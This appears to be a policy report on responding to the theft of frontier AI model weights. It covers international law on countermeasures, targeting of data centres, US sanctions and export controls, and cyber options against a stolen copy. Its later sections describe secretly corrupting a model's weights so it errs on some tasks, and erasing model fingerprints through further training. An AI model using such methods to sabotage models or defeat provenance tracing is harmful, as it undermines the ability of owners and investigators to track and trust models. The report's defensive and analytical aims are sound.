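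If the victim state wrongly decides that the theft was unlawful, or blames the wrong state, its own response is unlawful, as the International Law Commission explains in its commentary. The victim also may not aim a countermeasure at a third country. If China ran the stolen model on rented servers in Malaysia, China's breach would not excuse an American intrusion into Malaysian computers.

Before taking countermeasures, the victim must call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. The commission lets a state skip the notice when it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights, for example by freezing money that the other state could withdraw within hours. The UK government goes further and says a state may sometimes skip even the initial demand, if a warning would expose secret cyber capabilities or make the operation fail. This exception would matter a great deal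 after a model theft, because the thief could copy the model again within minutes of a warning. But a secret operation can't pressure a thief who doesn't know what the victim wants.

A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury. When France refused to let Pan Am switch to smaller aircraft in London on its flights to Paris, the United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal accepted the American response in 1978, although it was rather harsher, because an important principle was at stake as well as money. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube. Hungary had broken a treaty between them by abandoning a joint dam project, but the diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. By the same reasoning, the victim of one theft probably could not lawfully shut down a country's whole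 AI industry, even if the stolen model was very valuable.

Countermeasures must be as reversible as possible. They may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or breach the protections owed to diplomats and embassies.

### Necessity, and help from allies

A state that cannot prove a breach might plead necessity instead, which, unlike countermeasures, does not require showing that another state did anything wrong. But the action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A government might qualify if it had strong evidence that criminals were about to use a stolen model to disable hospitals and no police force could stop them in time, but a general fear of what the model could do would not be enough.

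A state also loses the plea if it contributed to the danger. Critics could argue that a government did so by leaving a frontier laboratory poorly protected, though this argument would be less credible coming from the thief. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may owe compensation for the damage it causes.

Allies can always respond with retorsion, but it is less certain whether they can take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Estonia argued in 2019 that they can, because some states cannot respond effectively alone, but France and Canada found too little support for this in existing law. The Cyber Law Toolkit treats Estonia's view as a proposal to develop the law. Austria, Denmark, Costa Rica, Ireland and Poland have since accepted collective countermeasures in a narrower set of cases, where a state violates an obligation owed to the whole international community. Austria's examples are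 aggression and genocide. The theft of one company's model would be very unlikely to qualify, so an American ally might have to limit itself to sanctions even if the United States could lawfully take countermeasures.

### Why theft is not an armed attack

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another without consent, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. A cyber operation can count as force if its effects are comparable to those of conventional weapons. Austria, for example, would treat a hack as force if it severely damaged a power station and caused a blackout for several hours. Austria also thinks non-physical damage may sometimes be enough.

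An armed attack is a graver form of force. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that arming and training the contras was a use of force, but that supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack. Copying a model's weights falls well short even of supplying weapons, because it injures nobody and destroys nothing, however much the model is worth. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered China's AI development as a whole and found it extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

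In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a bid to dominate other states with superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks) could be considered an act of war, and that sabotaging the project would be self-defence. They accept that governments do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as the danger becomes clearer. A government could not safely rely on that forecast to justify force under current law.

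The thief's use of the model could give the victim a right of self-defence even if the theft did not. If a foreign military used the stolen copy to cause deaths or severe destruction, the victim could respond to that attack in self-defence. The UK and Austria also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. In either case, the victim would need evidence of the attack itself, because possession of a dangerous model is not evidence that the thief is about to use it.

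### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict governs what each side may attack once a war has begun. It applies equally to both sides, even if one started the war unlawfully, and it does not authorize anyone to start a war. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

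Lawyers had to apply this test to commercial data centres in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. A data centre run by an army is clearly a lawful target, and a commercial one that serves only civilians is clearly protected, as RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* explains. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept (2026) that centres supporting the Pentagon's shared cloud programme are lawful targets. But according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the particular building must serve military operations, or be about to do so, and a company's contract with the military is not enough.

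There was no public evidence that armed forces were using the Amazon centres. Another researcher, Vincent Boulanin, told Euronews (2026) that the centres were very likely purely civilian and that the attack was therefore unlawful. Iranian state television had said the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker must establish a target's role before attacking it. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must presume the building is civilian.

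In wartime, a data centre that ran a stolen model for military hacking would probably count as a military objective. If a data centre had used the model to train smaller systems before the war but had since returned to civilian work, the earlier training would not be enough to make it one. Just Security notes that past training of a military system does not suffice, because destroying the building no longer hinders the enemy.

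Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Lawyers generally treat the whole building as a military objective if part of it qualifies. The attacker must still not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and lawyers disagree about how to count damage to the civilian part of the building. The United States and Israel leave out civilian parts that nobody could attack separately, while the International Committee of the Red Cross includes them. On either view, the attacker must count civilians likely to be killed or injured, including patients who lose critical medical services, but not mere inconvenience.

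The indirect harm can be very hard to predict. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) notes that an accidental fire at a French data centre in 2021 took more than 3.6 million webpages offline. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, takes the view that a data centre can be a military objective even if backups exist elsewhere. But backups reduce the advantage of destroying it, so an attacker could justify less civilian harm if the enemy had stored the stolen model in several places. Some of those places might be in neutral countries, where a strike could widen the war.

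### One theft and four responses

Suppose Chinese intelligence officers copy an unreleased model from an American laboratory without damaging the laboratory's systems. China's military runs the copy on a cluster of chips in a commercial data centre in China and uses it to look for software flaws. Civilian customers use the rest of the building. The United States is sure of these facts, and so far nobody has been hurt.

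| Act | If any unauthorised access is a breach | If only certain effects are a breach | If sovereignty is not a separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theft | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Lawful unless coercive |
| Ordinary sanctions | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Deleting the copy remotely | Lawful only as a countermeasure | Possibly unlawful, with no right to countermeasures | Lawful unless coercive |
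| Disabling the cluster temporarily | Lawful only as a countermeasure | Unlawful, with no right to countermeasures | Lawful unless coercive |
| Bombing the data centre | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Washington could refuse visas to the officers involved, bar American firms from dealing with the laboratory that received the model and block chip sales to it. These are normally acts of retorsion, and Braverman stressed that states can take them whether or not the hostile act was unlawful. Some sanctions need more justification. Freezing the Chinese state's own assets could breach several obligations, so it might have to qualify as a countermeasure. Trade restrictions can also conflict with World Trade Organization rules, though the United States would probably invoke the exception for essential security interests.

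Deleting the copy would match the injury most closely, because China would lose only what it had stolen. But deletion does not fit neatly within the rules on countermeasures, because it is hard to reverse and because the United States would be doing what China is obliged to do instead of pressing China to do it. The United States could answer that the International Law Commission requires reversibility only as far as possible, and that deletion restores the situation that existed before the theft.

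The effects-based view, in the middle column of the table, is the worst for the victim. Under it, a theft that leaves everything running is probably not a breach, but deleting the copy might be one, because the Chinese system would stop working. The United States would then have no earlier breach to justify its response. Under the British view, the theft would not be a breach either, but the United States might not need one to justify deletion, which would also be lawful unless it was coercive. Corn and Jensen reason similarly about sabotaging China's AI training data. They found no rule against cyber sabotage as such and thought carefully limited operations could remain lawful, depending partly on the saboteur's aim.

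Shutting down the cluster for a few days is easier to reverse than deletion, which helps it qualify as a countermeasure if the theft breached international law. But it would harm others more if the data centre's civilian customers also lost service, and the United States would have to limit that harm. Destroying the chips by cyber means would be riskier still, because lasting physical damage could count as force, which no countermeasure may involve. It is uncertain which cyber operations count as force. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was a use of force, but by 2024 no state had said so, according to Corn and Jensen.

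Bombing the data centre in peacetime would start a war, and it would be a use of force on any view of sovereignty. China could veto a Security Council resolution authorising it, and the theft would not give the United States a right of self-defence. A plea of necessity would not excuse the attack either, because it cannot override the basic ban on force. In a war already under way, the military's use of the cluster could make the building a lawful target.

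## What can indictments, sanctions and export restrictions achieve?

After a theft, a government can usually bring criminal charges, impose sanctions or restrict exports without breaking international law or risking anyone's life. The United States has used all of these against Chinese companies and citizens, including an engineer who stole AI secrets from Google. Charges can lead to prison for people within a court's reach, and sanctions and export restrictions can cut companies off from banks, customers and chips, but none of these measures deletes the stolen model.

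### Whom each tool reaches

| Tool | Who is within reach | What officials must show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret charge | People in US custody or in a country that will extradite them | Theft of a secret, beyond reasonable doubt | Suspects who stay in China |
| Economic espionage charge | The same people | Also that the accused intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit | Links to a state are hard to prove |
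| Entity List | Companies that buy American goods or technology | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | New subsidiaries and cloud services |
| Blocking sanctions under emergency powers | Anyone who needs dollars or American business partners | Conduct covered by a declared national emergency | Laboratories with little foreign business |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Foreigners who stole trade secrets or knowingly benefited | A significant theft that threatens security or the economy | The same laboratories |
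| Limits on cloud computing | Chinese companies that rent chips abroad | Where the customer has its headquarters | Chips already in China |

Each count of trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, and each count of economic espionage up to fifteen. Model weights should qualify as a trade secret, because a developer keeps them confidential and profits from being the only one to have them. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), it is a new legal question whether the outputs a distiller collects would qualify. Developers also sell those outputs to customers. The US government would therefore have a simpler case over stolen weights than it has had over distillation.

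The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, runs the Entity List. It can announce that it will presume against granting licences for exports to a listed company. But the list covers goods, software and technology, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) pointed out that BIS did not count cloud computing or access to a model over the internet among them. An American cloud company might therefore be free to keep serving a listed company, even if Nvidia could not sell it chips.

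Blocking sanctions go further by freezing a target's property in the United States and forbidding Americans to deal with the target. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the Treasury impose them after the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. The freeze automatically extends to any company that is at least half owned by the target. Many foreign banks also comply because they need access to dollars. An existing emergency order covers hacking, and in January 2025 the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* announced sanctions on a company linked to a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone networks.

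The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act became law in January 2023. It applies when a theft of trade secrets threatens US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. Because the Act also covers those who knowingly benefit, a laboratory that bought stolen weights from a gang could face sanctions even if nobody could prove it had ordered the theft. The president must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on an offending company. One of these, in the text published by WIPO Lex, bars the company's executives and controlling shareholders from the United States. When the State Department first used the Act, against the broker Operation Zero, it also penalised the broker's owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates,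 according to King & Spalding.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He began stealing files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). By April 2023 he had uploaded thousands of pages describing the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, including chip designs meant to reduce Google's dependence on Nvidia. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a model's weights, so the files would have helped someone build a training system but would not have let them run a Google model.

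Ding also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024, and prosecutors expanded the charges in February 2025. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that two months later the judge, Vince Chhabria, said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country.

The trial took 11 days in January 2026. Prosecutors said Ding had wanted to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government build an AI supercomputer and design chips, according to the Northeast Herald's *US*. They said 105 of the documents were confidential. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer told the jury Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret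 theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the theft was for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

Chhabria disagreed with that description. In June he wrote that prosecutors had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex, but he put off deciding whether they had proved that Ding also meant to benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August he ruled that they had not, and threw out all seven espionage convictions. A private company in China is not the Chinese state, and the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would help the state. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He upheld the convictions for trade-secret theft.

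Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts. A judge may overturn a guilty verdict only when no reasonable jury could have reached it, so the department needs to show only that a reasonable jury could have convicted Ding on those counts on the evidence. Ding is appealing against his remaining convictions.

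Ding's sentence was short compared with the seven years Peter Williams received for selling hacking tools to Operation Zero. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses. Williams had caused his employer a heavy loss, but Ding's lawyers could argue that Google had lost nothing because it still had its files. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would probably receive a longer sentence than Ding, because prosecutors could point to what the developer had spent training the model.

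On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities. One was MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake in the company, and the other three were linked to MiraclePlus (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The department said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets since 5 January 2023, when the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act became law. Ding did most of his year of uploading before that date.

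China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" the next day. It called the sanctions egregious, denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

The State Department did not have to prove a link to Beijing, as prosecutors had tried and failed to do, and it could sanction companies that American courts could not try. It also penalised an investor that nobody had publicly shown to have received Google's files. That may make other Chinese investors ask founders where their technology came from, at least if those investors need foreign partners. But the sanctions came nearly four and a half years after Ding started uploading the files, and a stolen model would be obsolete by then.

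### The response to distillation

Washington has moved more cautiously against large Chinese AI developers than against Ding's small company. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed memorandum NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The administration promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and work with them on best practices. It promised only to "explore a range of measures" on penalties. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

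The House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before the memorandum. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies that extract capabilities from American models and the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A panel led by the Commerce Department would then vote on adding them, and some of their majority-owned affiliates, to the Entity List. The president could also block their property.

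*From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends that discretion because a president who can withhold sanctions has something to offer in return for better behaviour, but the discretion also lets a president do nothing. Supporters hoped to attach the bill to annual defence legislation. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

The administration already had the power to list companies and had chosen not to use it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a June Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List in 2025, but that the administration had held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*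 (2026) relaxed the policy on selling some advanced chips to China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

The Treasury threatened penalties in July, and in September three security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation. In November, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China issued a joint report with a set of recommendations headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". The committees evidently did not think accusations had been enough.

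### Raising the pressure in three phases

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs* sets out the most detailed plan for stronger measures. In the first phase, BIS would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. In the second, the president would declare an emergency over the misappropriation of American AI and forbid American cloud companies to supply the three with computing power for training. The Treasury would also sanction the executives and engineers behind the campaigns and the resellers who supplied the accounts. Other designations would restrict the companies' access to American investors and Pentagon contracts. If the companies still did not stop, the government would move to the third phase, blocking all their property and threatening to do the same to foreign cloud companies and chip smugglers that helped them.

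The gradual approach is meant to change the companies' conduct. At each stage, the United States would tell the companies what they must do to have the pressure lifted, such as stopping the campaigns and dismantling the fraudulent accounts. Imposing full blocking sanctions at the outset would use up that leverage and invite retaliation. CNAS recommends a similar sequence but would start by blocking the resellers, and would bar designated Chinese developers from using American models as well as American chips.

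The plan would work better against distillation than against the theft of weights. A distiller has to keep returning for the outputs of each new model, so a promise to stop has some value, and American developers can partly check it in their own account records. A thief who has copied the weights does not need to return. No inspector could confirm that the laboratory had deleted every copy, so Washington would do better to tie sanctions relief to conduct it can observe. It could demand that the laboratory not publish the weights or sell access to the model, and keep the heaviest sanctions in reserve in case it did. This would not address secret military use.

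### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in other countries. A new BIS rule restricted this on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's peak speed and the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of those chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

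The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future chips. This puts pressure on the data centre's owner, who will want to buy more chips, rather than on the Chinese tenant.

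BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Its announcement did not mention stolen models or distillation. Even if Washington had meant the rule as a penalty for theft, it would be a poor one, because it covers every company headquartered in China and no developer can escape it by behaving better.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports early estimates of the rule's effects from the research firm SemiAnalysis. By 5 December the firm had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. It also suggested that Chinese laboratories might move training back to China and keep running finished models overseas. One reason could be that a developer can spread customers' requests among separate data centres, each below the threshold, more easily than it can split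 up a large training run. These figures come from one firm and cover less than three weeks, and most existing contracts still have until February.

The same rule formally abolished the export control on advanced model weights that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created under Biden. The Trump administration had already stopped enforcing that control. A foreign spy would have ignored the licence requirement, but an employee who sent controlled weights to China without a licence could have faced up to 20 years in prison for an export offence. Prosecutors would not have had to prove any benefit to the Chinese government, the element they failed to prove against Ding.

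### How companies get around restrictions

The United States added Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, to its Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this as a sign that China is no longer safely behind in cybersecurity. The listing did not stop Zhipu from building, within 20 months, the kind of model that most worries Washington, though the company might have done even better with free access to American chips.

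Companies can get around a listing in several ways. Kharon, a risk intelligence company cited by Just Security, found that listed Chinese technology firms have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Chinese laboratories have also carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia and used smuggled chips. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars China from buying. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about 750,000 chips.

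In September 2025, BIS tried to cover subsidiaries with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, much as blocking sanctions already do. That November, the government suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a trade truce with China. The rule is back in force unless Washington has extended the suspension.

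BIS also bases its licence requirements for advanced chips on where the customer is headquartered. In May 2026 it confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). These rules work against subsidiaries whose owners are on record, but a smuggler can still evade them by putting a friend's name on the papers.

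A stolen model's capabilities could also spread beyond the company under sanctions. The company could use the model to train smaller ones and publish them, and other Chinese developers could build on those without dealing with the company itself. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a study that found capabilities extracted from American models already spreading in this way. Sanctions on one company would do little to limit this spread.

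### Costs at home and Chinese retaliation

American cloud companies would have to screen their customers for links to any laboratory on the Entity List. Blocking sanctions would cause more trouble, because many American businesses have built products on free Chinese models. The House committees investigated the use of these models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. If the Treasury blocked a developer's property, Americans who had already downloaded its models might not know whether they could keep running them. The Treasury could reduce the damage by giving users time to switch and issuing general licences for harmless uses.

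China can retaliate too, though not very effectively against the companies whose models it steals. American AI laboratories do little business in China, so Beijing has few sales to block. Its strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. Just Security cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the United States lacks meaningful capacity to separate the heavier rare earths and has little buffer against a long interruption in supply.

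The Affiliates Rule is a limited example of this. Ten days after it appeared in 2025, China announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths, and President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Within a few weeks the two sides agreed to suspend both the rule and the new Chinese controls for a year. Beijing had other grievances too, but Washington had temporarily given up its main remedy for evasion by subsidiaries.

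Heavier penalties therefore depend less on new legal powers than on how much retaliation the United States is willing to bear. The president could already have listed DeepSeek in 2025. The sanctions on Ding's company were easier to impose because little trade was at stake, but for the same reason they put little pressure on Beijing. A government that expects to need stronger sanctions after a model theft should stockpile rare earths first. It should also tie each penalty to the theft and state the conditions for lifting it, so that Beijing has less reason to treat the dispute as a general trade war.

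### Do fewer chips mean less use of stolen weights?

Running one copy of a stolen model takes very few chips. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 15 of them could hold the weights. If the model needed the same amount of memory again to run, one copy would take 30 chips, which would fit in four standard servers. A Chinese company can still rent about 760 chips in a foreign data centre without triggering the November rule. That is enough to run about 25 copies, each handling many requests at once.

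A military unit looking for flaws in American software might need no more than that. Even a thousand copies would take 30,000 chips, or 4 per cent of the 750,000 restricted chips implied by SemiAnalysis' estimate. No realistic export restriction would stop a determined state from obtaining so few chips, and such a state would be unlikely to run a secret military project on rented foreign machines in any case.

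Other uses need far more chips. Selling access to hundreds of millions of customers could occupy hundreds of thousands of them. CNAS argues that chip controls limit how well Chinese developers can turn copied capabilities into stronger models and deploy them at scale, and this should also apply to stolen weights. A stolen model that speeds up AI research would still need chips to run the experiments it proposed, and those chips would be unavailable for China's other AI projects.

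Export restrictions would hinder a rival that wanted to build the next model or compete for customers more than one that wanted to break into networks. They also work slowly, because they block new chip purchases but leave installed chips running for years. The restrictions therefore have to be in place well before the theft if a shortage of computing power is to limit what the thief can do.

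## Can a cyber operation delete, spoil or trace a stolen model?

Sanctions and export restrictions do not remove the stolen file from the thief's systems. An intelligence service or a military cyber unit might get into the network that holds the file and delete it, or alter it so that the model works badly. It might instead try to find out where the model has gone and who is using it. Deletion has to reach every copy, and spoiling works only while the thief keeps using the altered copy. Tracing changes nothing on the thief's systems, but someone has to be able to examine the suspect model.

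### Deleting every copy

A laboratory running a stolen model would load it onto several groups of servers, keep backups and perhaps pass copies to other teams. A two-terabyte model also fits on a portable disk, which someone can unplug and store offline.

Suppose the thief has ten copies, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and erasing each one, independently of the others. The chance of erasing all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. On average one copy survives, and the thief can make any number of new copies from it. To have a 90 per cent chance of erasing all ten, the attacker would need a 99 per cent chance with each. If there were 50 copies, a 99 per cent chance with each would give only a 61 per cent chance of erasing them all.

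The copies may not be independent. If all ten are on one network and the attacker controls that network, the chance of erasing them all could be close to 90 per cent. But a remote attacker has almost no chance of erasing an offline disk, and one such disk is enough to defeat the operation. A state that expects retaliation has good reason to keep one. Any smaller models it had already trained with the stolen model would also survive.

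The attacker can't confirm success either. It can watch files disappear from machines it has entered, but not from machines it doesn't know about. Suppose it puts the chance of complete success at 35 per cent, then watches for six months and sees no sign of the model. If it had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a surviving copy, the silence raises its estimate only to 43 per cent:

P(all erased | silence) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.7) ≈ 0.43

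A government should therefore plan as if the thief still has the model, however well the operation seemed to go.

### What Australia deleted

The best-known precedent began in October 2022, when hackers stole data on nearly 10 million customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, traced 502 gigabytes of the data to ZServers, a Russian company that rented servers to criminals and ignored requests to take material down. ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement* reports that ASD cut the company off from its own servers. Abigail Bradshaw, ASD's head, said the agency had deleted about 250 terabytes of stolen data in a year of operations with British and American partners against several such hosts.

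That total covers victims around the world, and the Medibank files would make up only 0.2 per cent of it. The podcast Risky Business' *ASD torched Zservers data while admins were drunk* described the operation more dramatically than the agency did. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–25*, the defence minister wrote only that the operation had "disrupted criminal infrastructure" used to host stolen personal data. ASD could not have erased every copy of the Medibank records, because the hackers had already posted some of them on the dark web. The operation did not put ZServers out of business either. In February 2025, days after Australia, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the company, Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam.

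Outsiders can do little to check such results. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) can publish only limited information about its performance because its work is classified, according to its *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). It judges its operations against foreign cyber threats by whether government officials confirm that they had a "high impact", and officials confirmed this for 2024–25.

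A case ASD disclosed in October 2026 is closer to what a government would want after a model theft. The agency received a tip that someone was selling 5 terabytes of data stolen from a business, which did not yet know about the breach. The Hacker News' *Australia Gets Into Amadey Malware Backend* (2026) reported that ASD broke in and destroyed the data, including an estimated 4.8 million files stolen from Australians, before anyone could buy it. The weights of a frontier model would be about as large. Even though it acted before a sale, ASD could be sure only that it had destroyed the copy it found, and a foreign army would probably keep more backups than a criminal seller.

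Evidence that a state has wiped files another state stole from it is much weaker. In 2015 The Register's *Oz spooks hack, try to fry Middle East servers* relayed a newspaper report, based on unnamed intelligence sources, that the Australian Signals Directorate had attacked servers in an unidentified Middle Eastern country whose government was stealing Australian secrets. The attack supposedly wiped data and damaged the servers' cooling fans. Even if the story is true, the other government may have had backups.

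### Spoiling the thief's copy

An attacker could instead alter the weights so that the model makes more mistakes, perhaps only on certain tasks. The thief would notice a deleted file at once, but might waste months on bad results from a subtly damaged model. The United States used much the same method in the 1980s, when it supplied doctored chips to the Soviet Union.

However, Soviet engineers had no good version of those chips to compare with the bad ones. A thief with a clean backup of the model can routinely check the file in use against it, detect even a tiny change, and restore the original with very little loss. To do lasting damage, the attacker would have to alter the model before the thief made a backup. That would usually require knowing about the theft in advance, in which case it would be better to prevent it.

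A thief that discovers the damage might still distrust its other copies and spend time testing them. But if nobody discovers the damage and a foreign army has connected the spoiled model to weapons or a power grid, its mistakes could hurt people who had nothing to do with the theft, and the attacker could not control when or where.

Deleting or spoiling a stolen model may only delay the thief, so the value of either depends on what the victim does with the time. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious software flaws that its developer also knows about, and software companies fix a quarter of the remaining flaws each month. After a three-month delay, the thief would have about 420 left to exploit. If the thief restores a backup in two days, it would still have almost all of them. Similarly, if the thief is a laboratory that would have matched the stolen model with its own work in six months,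 a three-month delay halves the period in which the theft gives it an advantage. That may matter a good deal if the model speeds up research.

### Tracing a model by its fingerprint

If investigators obtain the thief's file unaltered, they can compare it with the original. If the thief has trained the model further, or investigators can only query it, they need a fingerprint, which is a feature that identifies a model and its descendants. Developers can insert a fingerprint during training, such as the response to a secret passphrase that Banerjee describes, or measure features the model already has.

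A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. The software that selects each word usually adds it, so a thief who copies only the weights and runs them with different software gets output without the watermark. Watermarks are more useful against distillation, because a model trained on watermarked text can pick up traces of the pattern.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) provides some of the clearest error rates. Its method uses specially designed prompts to which a model and its descendants tend to respond in the same way. The researchers tested it on altered versions of two small open models. Some versions had received further training. Others had gone through quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. These are the results when the researchers could see only the text that a suspect model produced:

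| Original model | Change to the copy | Copies recognised | Unrelated models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Further training | 94.4% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Further training | 88.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Quantization | 87.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Quantization | 96.9% | 0.6% |

The method missed as many as one copy in eight but rarely flagged an unrelated model. Even if a test wrongly flagged none of 300 unrelated models, the true false-alarm rate could be about 1 per cent. A match would still be strong evidence. If investigators put the probability that one model descends from another at 30 per cent before the test, a match would raise it to 97 per cent, assuming 90 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms.

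A thief can remove some fingerprints by training the model further. *KinGuard* (2026) trained fingerprinted models on public datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples, which completely erased the marks left by one earlier method, Chain & Hash, and made another unreliable. *EverTracer* (2025) reported detection rates close to zero for Chain & Hash after similar training. Both papers propose fingerprints that rely on material the model has absorbed more deeply than a trigger phrase, and both found that these lasted better. Most of the models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also kept their marks after training on a general dataset and a medical one. But each paper was testing its own method, and a state laboratory could retrain a model far more heavily. A match is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure to find one.

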